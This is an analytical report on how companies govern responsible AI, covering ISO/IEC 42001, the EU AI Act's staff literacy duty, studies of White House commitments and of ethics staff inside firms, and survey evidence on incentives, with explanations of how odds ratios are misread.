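ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can hire an independent auditor to certify that it conforms, and Google has obtained certificates for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace.

The standard requires a company to set AI objectives that are consistent with its AI policy. The objectives must be measurable if practicable, and the company must monitor, communicate and, when necessary, update them. For each objective, it must also plan what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will be finished and how it will evaluate the results. At the hiring company, such a plan would have specified who had to run the fairness test.

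Meeting the competence requirements also takes more than tracking training completion rates. A company has to determine what skills are needed by people whose work affects its AI performance, make sure they have those skills through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. If it trains people to fill a gap, it has to evaluate whether the training worked.

However, the company chooses its own objectives. It could choose "all staff complete the fairness course" or "the tool misses no more than 10% of qualified women". Both are measurable, but the standard does not require the second. It also does not require a company to tie any objective to pay or performance reviews. An auditor mainly checks that the management system exists and that staff follow it. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence against simple decoupling, but weak evidence that the policies achieve their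 purpose.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "sufficient" AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, from interface, points out that the Act did not define "sufficient" and that European Commission guidance prescribed no curriculum, test or certificate. The Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* did warn that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

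The EU has since weakened the duty through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the text quoted by 9am.works, a website for freelancers. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* calls the new requirements softened. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the learning platform AI Campus welcomes the change as pragmatic and stresses that the duty remains mandatory.

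In effect, the amendment replaces a vague outcome, that staff should know enough, with an activity. The new rule is easier for a small firm to follow and for an inspector to check, but a company can now argue that it complied by offering suitable courses. Both versions concern what staff know, and experiments are needed to find out whether training changes what people do.

### How companies scored on their White House commitments

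In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked public documents for evidence that all 16 had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met it. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

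The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members include most of the largest AI developers, so the difference may be due more to their size or line of business than to their membership in the forum.

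The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this area, 17% and 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company that scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models, and others may have kept quiet for security reasons. The next lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Security is a poor reason to keep quiet about that, because a reward scheme works better when people know about it.

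The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 made no such models, and many received their points automatically. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but they would do that in any advertisement.

One indicator directly relevant to incentives inside companies was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to identify the team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a much smaller AI developer, did so, by describing how safety assessments formed part of the process before a launch and how their teams could block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed this point. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not show that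 OpenAI's safety staff had no power.

That limit applies to the whole exercise, because Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score below a careless one that publishes a lot. The researchers also gave companies credit for positive steps even when their other actions worked against those steps. Meta earned its point on protecting children by partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because many companies may already have been doing the same things.

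Companies sometimes gave themselves more credit for compliance than Wang and colleagues did. The business software company Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to find flaws because it has a bug bounty scheme, which pays people who report them. Wang and colleagues didn't award the point because Salesforce hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions taken to meet it, but noted that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

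### Ethics washing, or something to invoke?

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing can find plenty of support. The companies choose the examples and figures in their reports, which they publish partly to influence customers and regulators. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, describes Google's latest report as largely aimed at reassuring users and policymakers. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* finds the report as focused on promoting AI's benefits as on preventing harm. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company hasn't changed anything.

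Defenders reply that a written procedure is useful even if a company published it for the sake of its reputation. An engineer who thinks a product needs a Sensitive Use review can point to three published criteria, which is easier than persuading a product manager that the product feels wrong. Publication also gives outsiders something to check. Because Google's old list was public, they could see that the company had dropped its promise on weapons. Wang and colleagues could catch Salesforce's overstatement because Salesforce had made a specific claim.

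The defenders have better evidence about outsiders, who have made these checks, than about staff. Their argument about staff is plausible, but a company's report can't establish whether an engineer who invokes the rules gets a review or is just seen as difficult. The critics are right that the reports leave out the figures that would matter most, but this doesn't prove that the companies intend to deceive. Lawyers might remove a count of refused launches because a plaintiff could use it in court, even if the reviewers were doing their job well.

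The reports of two very large firms are also limited evidence about companies in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress is uneven and isn't keeping pace with the deployment of AI. A smaller firm can easily copy Microsoft's three criteria, but will find it much harder to pay for reviewers who don't depend on the product team's goodwill.

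## Interview and field studies of people who do the work

Researchers have mostly asked staff what happens when someone tries to use the reviews and committees described in company reports. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, covers 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, and surveys in 28. Only three studies observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

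More than 120 of the 161 papers, or about three quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This count doesn't measure what share of companies have the problem, because a paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as one based on a thousand survey responses, and later researchers often built on earlier findings.

The reviewers also have a stake in this literature. All of them had published papers that met the review's inclusion criteria, and five of the nine work at Microsoft Research. They could be inclined to treat the field's familiar findings as settled, or to judge large companies' achievements kindly. But they list many failings by companies, which suggests that any bias in the companies' favor wasn't very strong.

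### What has improved since about 2023

In studies published between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Some believed that their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies are much more likely to know about these issues and to say that they matter. Most of these comparisons are loose, because the later researchers talked to different people. However, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

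Job titles and routines have changed too. In the early studies, a developer might come across a bias by chance, or test for one after a newspaper had found it. Deng and colleagues report that many participants since 2023 have described established procedures for fairness testing, some of which begin while a team is still deciding what to build. Companies have hired engineers, designers and policy analysts specifically for responsible AI, and good documentation is now a key performance indicator for a few of their staff.

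Companies can test for fairness routinely and still do it badly. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure their software offered without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. A few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

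Resources have improved least. Recent interviewees still describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed compared with the teams that build the models. Responsible AI teams often have to work within a schedule and budget that the product team sets, which leaves time for only a superficial check.

### Work that earns no credit

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), one of the earliest of these studies, examines how staff are rewarded. It draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, 21 of them in the United States. All worked on responsible AI, but 11 had no official role in it and volunteered their time. In the two-task model, these 11 were relying entirely on their private concern about harm. One interviewee said that many volunteers couldn't work out how to present this work in their performance evaluations.

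People with official roles had a related problem, because their companies mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left, so staff who had prevented a harm had to show this using measures designed for something else. Some thought a misleading measure was worse than none. Interviewees also complained that companies rewarded complex technical solutions even when a problem didn't need one, which is discouraging for anyone whose best advice is not to use AI.

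Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was close to release. Some of those volunteers risked their careers to do this.

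Rakova and colleagues asked interviewees what a better arrangement would look like. The interviewees wanted responsible AI included in product teams' KPIs and employees' performance reviews. Their answers are good evidence of what people in these jobs felt they lacked. But hardly any of them had worked under such a system, so they couldn't say whether it would work as they hoped.

Unpaid volunteers are probably less typical now that companies have created dedicated roles for responsible AI. But Deng and colleagues find the same complaints about time, money and recognition in papers from 2024 and 2025, and practitioners in several studies said that colleagues avoided responsible AI because other work came with more resources. Outside pressure has changed but still matters a great deal. Some companies now write policies and hire staff because they expect a law, sometimes well before anyone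 can enforce it.

### Persuading the people who own the launch

A company can hire ethics staff without giving them power over its products. Ali and colleagues held 25 interviews around 2022, mostly with current or former ethics staff at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because their job was largely to win support for changes they couldn't order.

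Most product teams received ethics staff politely. Difficulties arose when a recommendation needed time or money, because product managers controlled both and had a launch date to meet. A fairness evaluation might require new data or relabeling old data, and ethics staff sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for this. They had the most success when a team consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came to them after training the model, when the only choices left were a rushed repair or a delay.

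Ethics staff relied on tact and persuasion to get teams to work with them. One would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person attended the presentation. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. A third described trying to contact engineers often enough to get the work done without annoying them. The results varied with the people involved, and ethics staff sometimes gave up on teams that showed no interest.

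The usage targets made persuasion harder. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that slowing the platform down would lose the company less money than the harm it prevented would have. This required predicting the future, which the intern never saw anyone manage. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness wanted a numerical target, such as 80% or 85%, but the ethics staff often had no law or agreed standard to base one on. One interviewee had once been advised that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness a "North Star" metric, one of the few figures that all the company's teams work towards.

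Frequent reorganisations then undid some of the diplomacy. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier colleagues had already tried. Reorganisations disrupt people whose influence depends on personal relationships more than people whose authority comes with the job.

Ethics staff also ran personal risks. One person who had started a company's AI ethics work left after realising that whoever had to announce a serious problem just before a launch would have no protection. Many interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, whose experience of discrimination could make it hard to stay silent. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made international news.

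Ali and colleagues also sought views from outside the ethics teams. They interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never needed the fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six replies from personal contacts prove very little, but some ethics teams may have trouble persuading product managers because the managers don't know the teams exist.

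Later studies describe much of this too. Ethics staff in many companies still depend on goodwill, their jobs are insecure, and Deng and colleagues report burnout among people who repeatedly go beyond their roles to get the work done. There is less evidence on reorganisations, and the review doesn't list them among the main persistent obstacles.

### Reviews that stop short of the product

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under compulsory impact assessments, and most of those few liked the assessments. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked whether such procedures change the products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers, researchers, and product or project managers. Five of the 26 did this work as contractors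 or volunteers.

At some of these companies, the procedures had become well established. Ethics staff described introducing an optional release review, chasing teams to take part, and eventually getting senior managers to make it compulsory. Some tried to agree on joint KPIs with product teams. Others built fairness measures into the software that ran A/B tests, so that engineers saw them next to the business results without extra work.

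However, the interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement places little burden on a product team, while a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature that the sales staff want to advertise. One participant observed that getting a fairness measure into the testing software did not mean that people would act on it. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the release date was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

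Several disputes ended in partial fixes. One ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team found the ability to answer them exciting and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. One company hurriedly blocked a list of words before public demonstrations and broke several of its other systems. One team couldn't get proper access to its own company's product and had to write programs to collect the output, much as an outsider would. Staff already knew about some of the failures that made the news after a release.

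Ahlawat and colleagues also found that many ethics staff didn't want the final say. They saw their job as supplying accurate information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. One scientist was frustrated by the compromises but still thought this was the right way to decide. Ethics staff with limited authority therefore don't necessarily want more.

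Companies have since moved further towards compulsory checks. Deng and colleagues describe leading firms that require products to meet risk thresholds before release. But their review finds that boards with power over individual AI systems are still rare, and those in place often lack clear authority or a proper connection to development work. Auditors had the same difficulty earlier. In a 2022 survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't implement.

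### When the values themselves conflict

Even with more authority and better rewards, staff would still disagree about what the responsible choice is. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations between April and June 2022. A recruitment agency found the participants, who held a wide range of jobs, including engineering, design, management and policy. All but one worked for a US-based organisation.

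Some principles conflicted with each other. A team that discovers a fairness problem often wants to collect more data about users' race or sex, which creates a privacy problem. A senior data scientist also described a disagreement within the team. About half believed that one set of values could apply to all the organisation's products, while the other half vehemently insisted that values depend on the project. Putting a fairness target in everyone's OKRs wouldn't settle this disagreement.

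Clients also disagreed with developers. One company was building a model to control street lighting, and its staff wanted to give priority to areas with more crime so that people there wouldn't be left in the dark. The client expected vandals in those areas to break the lights again and cared more about efficiency. Both arguments were reasonable, but the client was paying, and the staff stopped raising the matter.

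Values that are easy to measure had a further advantage. Eighteen of the 23 interviewees were comfortable discussing privacy and security, for which companies already had compliance departments and established methods. Some practitioners gave lower priority to values that seemed abstract or had no benchmark, such as avoiding harm in general. A company that adds ethics to its targets could easily make this worse, because it will probably start with the values it already knows how to measure.

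Varanasi and Goyal also met people much like the volunteers Rakova and colleagues described. One manager called them "responsible innovation vigilantes". They pushed for ethical work from inside their teams, usually on top of their ordinary jobs and with little recognition. Two practitioners said the strain of doing both had led people to give up.

The conflicts persist in newer research. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI principles, and privacy came first in all of them. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in 2022 and 2023 and lower in 2024 and 2025, though different samples could explain the change. Generative AI has also made fairness harder to assess, because a model can write almost anything and teams have no obvious set of outputs to compare.

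### Engineers with little power to act

Most software engineers have no ethics team to consult. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software in general and let engineers decide what counted as an ethical concern. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most frequent concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). A fairness checklist does little to address some of these concerns, such as an engineer's objection to building navigation software for military drones.

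The outcome of a concern depended partly on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer noticed a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. There had recently been several serious crane accidents, and the company investigated immediately and found a data entry error. Another engineer suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand and was told that nobody had asked for it. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the entire business but felt there was no point in telling the founders, because they were unlikely to close the company.

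Widder and colleagues found that money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and organisational incentives limited what engineers could do about ethical problems. Programmers are well paid and in many ways powerful, but one who could lose a visa along with the job is in a weak position to refuse a task. The researchers conclude that training people to spot ethical problems isn't enough, since their participants had already spotted them, and argue for helping engineers build power, including collective power.

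A later survey suggests that such concerns remain common. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, commissioned by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Nearly three quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security feature for watching citizens. The researchers warned that refusing could be "career-limiting".

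The 74% figure doesn't measure how many developers would act against their conscience, because the question was hypothetical and some may think such a security feature is justified. IT Brew also quotes an experienced developer who says that many organisations will move someone off a project if they ask privately. That helps the employee, but the company can still give the work to someone else.

### Start-ups

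Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from established companies. Start-ups seem to find responsible AI work even harder to support, according to six studies that Deng and colleagues cite. In one, from 2021, people at small businesses and start-ups agreed that they ought to check their models for bias and explain how the models worked. But they were trying to keep their companies in business and had no dedicated team for this work.

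A company of eight can't easily have separate staff for harm prevention, which economic theory recommends. Its engineers have to build the product and also prevent harm, and their shares may be worthless unless the product succeeds. At a small firm, though, a founder who cares about the issue can change the plan in an afternoon, without spending months winning over other departments. The interview studies offer little evidence of how often founders do this.

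Leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit neatly into either group. They have grown very fast and work on unusually high-stakes products, and Deng and colleagues specifically point to a lack of research on them.

### Selling ethics as good business

People with little authority need arguments that persuade those who have it. They most often argue that responsible AI is good for the company because it prevents lawsuits and scandals, keeps customers' trust, and makes the product better. Both practitioners and researchers are divided over whether to rely on this argument.

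Ahlawat and colleagues found three ways of presenting ethics work that helped persuade product teams: as a response to regulation, as quality control, and as a way out of a crisis. The first was the most effective. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. During crises, ethics staff temporarily had much more freedom to change a model, and one engineer's emergency fix for sensitive content grew into a broader, permanent project.

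Many ethics staff sincerely believe the business argument for responsible AI. Some interviewees thought that a language model that invents facts or insults its users is a bad product. Customer demand can strengthen the argument. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which explainability work gained support once staff could show that customers were asking for it. Such demand is easier to act on than a promise of a better reputation in five years. Some management scholars go further and want companies to put the long-term financial value of responsible AI at the centre of their strategy.

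The objection to the business case for responsible AI is that it fails whenever the responsible choice is bad for business. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to start work that clearly hurt the product if skipping it posed no legal risk in the near future. Work on problems that affected few users was also hard to justify. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because so little content wouldn't affect its main targets. Another participant's team moved from transparency and explainability to legal compliance, and felt that it was now doing right by the company but not by the people who used its products.

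The business argument can make things worse. A company can reduce the risk of an embarrassing answer by blocking every mention of certain identities, but this also erases those groups from the product. Varanasi and Goyal spoke to a research director who worried that explainable AI was "largely an exercise in persuasion". The company would then be explaining its software to sell it, whether or not the software deserved the customer's trust. Other researchers in the 161-study review describe firms that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

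Interviewees in several studies say the business argument got them time and cooperation they wouldn't otherwise have had, so it has good support as a tactic. However, it is too narrow a standard for deciding which harms to prevent, because it protects customers and anyone else who can sue or embarrass the company, and neglects other people. Regulation can extend the argument to more people by making harm to them expensive for companies. But companies will then concentrate on whatever the regulator checks, so some harms will still be neglected.

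### Whose testimony this is

Most of these researchers found participants through personal contacts, recommendations or public appeals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Widder and colleagues asked for engineers who had had ethical concerns, and say their results can't show how common any concern is. People unhappy with their company's ethics may be more likely to volunteer, but people afraid of their employer have good reason not to, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

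Participants also come overwhelmingly from rich Western countries. Deng and colleagues report the share of studies with participants from the United States inconsistently, as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but they found only nine papers with participants from Asia. Several of those nine describe engineers who were enthusiastic about technical progress and much less concerned about its risks. German practitioners, by contrast, credited their country's tradition of works councils with helping to establish ethical practices. The obstacles at an American social media company may be quite different from those at a bank in Seoul.

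The evidence is also dated. The five interview studies described here collected their material between late 2019 and mid-2023, and most of the 161 papers concern systems that classify or predict. It is still largely unknown whether their findings apply to companies that build general-purpose models and agents.

Most importantly, researchers heard about decisions from people who often weren't present when they were made. Ethics staff could talk at length about the problems they had found and the measurements they had made, but many admitted to Ahlawat and colleagues that they didn't really know why a product team had accepted or rejected their advice. Smith and colleagues asked product managers some of these questions, but managers too can only give their own account. To know how often an ethics review changed a product, a researcher would need the review's recommendations, the version the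 company released, and some record of what happened to the people who used it. None of the five studies had all three.

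## Surveys that link incentives to practice

Staff who work on responsible AI often blame their companies' rewards. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* quotes a practitioner who complained, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." But interviews can't establish how common such rewards are, or whether people with better incentives behave differently. Smith and colleagues, with support from Google, looked for that difference among people who manage products.

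### What product managers said

The researchers first interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI in their work or were building it into products. Four in five worked in the technology industry, and 60% held senior or director-level posts. A large technology company in California sent the invitation to its employees and partners and assured them that it wouldn't see the data.

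Many of the 25 were unsure what responsible use meant. When the interviewer asked Danny (a pseudonym) about his company's AI principles, he answered "Let's Google" and read out what he found. Another, Peter, trusted that colleagues had already approved the AI tools he used, though he admitted that this might be "a cop-out". His reason was that so many teams had to sign off a product before its release.

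The interviewers also asked what the managers and their teams did to use generative AI responsibly. Virtually everyone described small actions, which the researchers call "micro-moments", such as checking whether the companies and web addresses in a chatbot's answer existed, or keeping private data out of other firms' models. Almost no one described bolder steps, such as delaying a release. Smith and colleagues suggest that managers may rarely have occasion to take such steps, may not notice the occasions that arise, or may not feel able to act on them.

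They conclude that product managers are "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior leaders set, rather than "gatekeepers" with independent ethical authority. Ethics staff in the earlier interview studies saw product managers as the people who decide. Both views could be right, since a manager may be able to refuse a fairness team two weeks of an engineer's time but not be able to move the launch date. Managers also have a motive to describe their power as limited, because it makes them seem less responsible for the result.

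### Who answered the survey

The researchers recruited 303 respondents through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each received $4 for about 15 minutes' work. The researchers preregistered the survey, putting their plans on record in advance.

The respondents were a much broader group than the interviewees. Only 49% described themselves as product managers, while 24% worked in product marketing and the rest were designers, engineers and others. About 20% were in IT, 16% in manufacturing and 12% in retail. People who used generative AI daily but didn't build anything with it could also take part.

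When the researchers asked what made responsible use difficult, 77% of respondents chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, 46% a lack of resources or tools, 39% a lack of training and 37% a lack of incentives. Only 17% chose unclear expectations or relevance to their role, so people were much more often confused about the general idea than about their own jobs. The answers aren't entirely consistent, because 27% chose "None", and at least 4% must have chosen both "None" and a lack of clarity for the two shares to add up to 104%.

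Few respondents reported the more demanding practices. About 25% said they audited generative AI tools, and 14% said they did adversarial testing (red teaming). These shares probably understate what AI developers do, because people who only use AI tools, such as a marketing manager who drafts advertisements with a chatbot, have little reason to run adversarial tests.

*The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* (Smith, 2025) reports that only 19% of respondents had incentives for responsible use, and that 37% listed the lack of incentives as a difficulty. If the remaining 81% had no incentives, at least 44% of respondents had none and didn't list this as a difficulty. *Gen AI Survey Report*, an unsigned analysis log whose figures match the survey's, shows that those who did list it felt more pressure from the business, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with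 3.43 for everyone else.

### Which practices went with incentives

Smith and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with other factors, to examine how eight practices related to four conditions. Principles, policies and leaders' commitment to responsible AI were each associated with all eight practices, and clear incentives were associated with six.

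| Practice | Resources needed, according to Smith and colleagues | Statistically clear link with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Taking responsible AI training | High | Yes |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | High | Yes |
| Testing for fairness or bias | High | Yes |
| Auditing generative AI tools | High | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | High | Yes |
| Asking about the data or model | Low | Yes |
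| Considering data privacy | Low | No |
| Building or using transparency approaches | Low | No |

Smith and colleagues explain this pattern by how much money and effort each practice takes. A manager can consider privacy just by reading an AI supplier's terms of service. An audit needs specialists, tools and the agreement of several teams, and even training requires the company to buy or create a course. The researchers therefore divide the practices into easy actions that individuals can take without incentives and more demanding collective ones that require them.

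The division fits the two-task model, in which a practice that takes hardly any time away from shipping needs little reward, and a manager's private concern may be enough. Privacy may also be a special case because companies already have compliance departments for it.

However, the data support the division only loosely. Asking about the data or model takes little effort, but it was still associated with incentives. Privacy and transparency each had an odds ratio of 1.55, where 1 would mean no link with incentives, but the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Only about 58 of the 303 respondents had incentives, which makes any comparison imprecise. If half of all respondents followed a practice, the 95% confidence interval around 1.55 would run from roughly 0.9 to 2.7. The survey therefore can't rule out a sizeable link between incentives and these two low-effort practices.

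"Require" is also too strong for the costly practices. Since 25% of respondents audited their tools and only 19% had incentives, some must have audited them without incentives. Smith and colleagues also list delaying a product among the actions that need incentives, but it wasn't one of the eight practices in the regressions.

### How to read "times more likely"

These regressions produce odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Smith and colleagues often describe it as how many times "more likely" a practice is, which most readers will take to mean how many times as many people do it.

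Suppose that 25.4% of managers without some condition audit their tools, and that the odds ratio for the condition is 2.5. The calculation is:

odds without the condition = 0.254 / 0.746 = 0.34

odds with the condition = 2.5 × 0.34 = 0.85

probability with the condition = 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.46

So 46% of managers with the condition audit their tools, which is 1.8 times as many, not 2.5 times.

Among respondents whose leaders had not expressed a commitment to responsible AI, 22.5% tested for bias, compared with 40.8% of those whose leaders had. The odds ratio is 2.38, and the second group is described in the analysis log as "2.38 times more likely" to test for bias, but the share that tested was only 1.8 times as large. In a summary for the World Economic Forum, Smith similarly wrote that people whose leaders had expressed a commitment were 2.4 times more likely to implement safeguards like assessing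 for bias. The difference of 18 percentage points is still substantial, and the researchers could have reported it directly.

The misunderstanding gets worse as the odds ratio grows. In their abstract, Smith and colleagues write that leadership commitment and principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". If 25.4% of people followed a practice without one of these conditions, an odds ratio of 14 would imply that 83% followed it with the condition, or just over three times as many. The share could be 14 times as large only if it started at about 7% or less.

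### Why the survey can't show cause

Each respondent described both the company and their own practices in the same questionnaire. Someone who thinks well of their employer may give favourable answers about both. Some people also just say yes more often than others.

Another problem is that managers may not know about their company's principles. In the search engine example, Danny's company had published its approach to AI, but he might well have told a survey that it had no principles. A manager who regularly tests for bias is more likely to have come across the company's principles and policies. The testing would then explain why the manager reports that the company has them, and the principles themselves might have had no effect.

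Differences between jobs could produce the same correlations. A person who builds AI products at a large technology firm is more likely than a retailer's marketing manager to have formal incentives for responsible AI and to have colleagues who do adversarial testing. Incentives and testing would then be correlated even if the incentives had no effect. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose convenient analyses after seeing the data, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

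Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and did not observe people at work. They recommend studying fewer organisations in more depth, with direct observation.

### Are incentives the missing piece?

Only 19% of respondents had incentives for responsible use, so most of these workplaces lack them. It's unclear whether adding them would do more than other changes. The other three conditions were associated with all eight practices, and the largest odds ratio for incentives was 4.14, far below the 14 that the researchers attribute to leadership and principles. These results suggest that a company that wanted more responsible practice would do better to start with its leaders.

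Smith and colleagues would reply that leadership commitment takes effect through incentives, so the two aren't alternatives. An interviewee called Jack similarly said that management has to tell employees "this is how you'll be measured", because otherwise everyone looks at OKRs and KPIs that are all about growth and speed.

This may be true of some companies, but most respondents with committed leaders didn't report incentives. Based on the log's figures, about 125 people had such leaders, more than twice the number who had incentives. Leaders can also influence staff in other ways, such as accepting a late launch or protecting the person who asked for it. Respondents with committed leaders felt more comfortable volunteering suggestions about responsible use, averaging 4.07 compared with 3.45 for the rest.

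A better defence of incentives is that the comparison with leadership may be biased against them. "Leadership commitment" is vague enough that contented employees may readily report it, whereas people usually know whether their own performance review covers responsible AI. If general goodwill produced some of the correlations, it would probably inflate those for leadership more than those for incentives. A reported incentive could also be anything from a line in a performance review to a large part of a bonus, and in the two-task model a small reward may have no effect.

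The survey is therefore consistent with incentives being very important, but it doesn't particularly support the idea that they come first. It also gives little reason to expect an ethics target to work in a company whose leaders plainly don't care about it.

The research team's advice to companies reflects this mixture. In their playbook, they advise business leaders to show commitment, write policies, define roles, provide training and align incentives with responsibility. They advise product managers to record their micro-moments and present them in performance reviews. This costs the company nothing, but it would mostly reward small actions that many managers already take without incentives.

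### How many companies have policies, owners and budgets

Larger surveys cover whole organisations, and senior staff usually answer them. Stanford HAI ran one with the consultancy McKinsey and included it in its 2026 AI Index. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents, none of whom were in China, were responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. The AI Index compares the results with those of a similar survey a year earlier.

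| Share of organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| No department mainly responsible for AI governance | 9% | 5% |
| Specialist AI governance roles mainly responsible | 14% | 17% |
| Actively reducing the risk of inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Actively reducing risks to equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |
| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |

The first three rows show companies setting up more formal structures. (The AI Index's summary wrongly describes the third row as growth of 17%. The share rose by three percentage points, to 17%.) But work on fairness became less common while policies spread. The share of organisations that considered fairness a relevant risk also fell, from 34% to 30%. Inaccuracy annoys customers directly, so a company has commercial reasons to work on it whatever its principles. The changes are uncertain, though, because the two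 rounds may have reached rather different companies.

Larger organisations expected to spend more on responsible AI. Most organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. For a company that large, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue.

A quarter of the organisations credited their responsible AI policies with reducing incidents, yet the share that had any incidents didn't change. Only about 40 organisations had an incident in the latest round, too few to support firm conclusions about trends. Nineteen per cent of organisations thought the policies had shortened the time it took to bring products to market, and 16% thought they had lengthened it.

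Respondents blamed slow progress mainly on gaps in knowledge and training (59%) and on limited resources or budgets (48%). Only 14% blamed a lack of executive support, but many respondents were probably executives themselves. Incentives weren't among the obstacles in the published results, so these figures can't be used to check Smith's finding that 37% of respondents said they lacked incentives.

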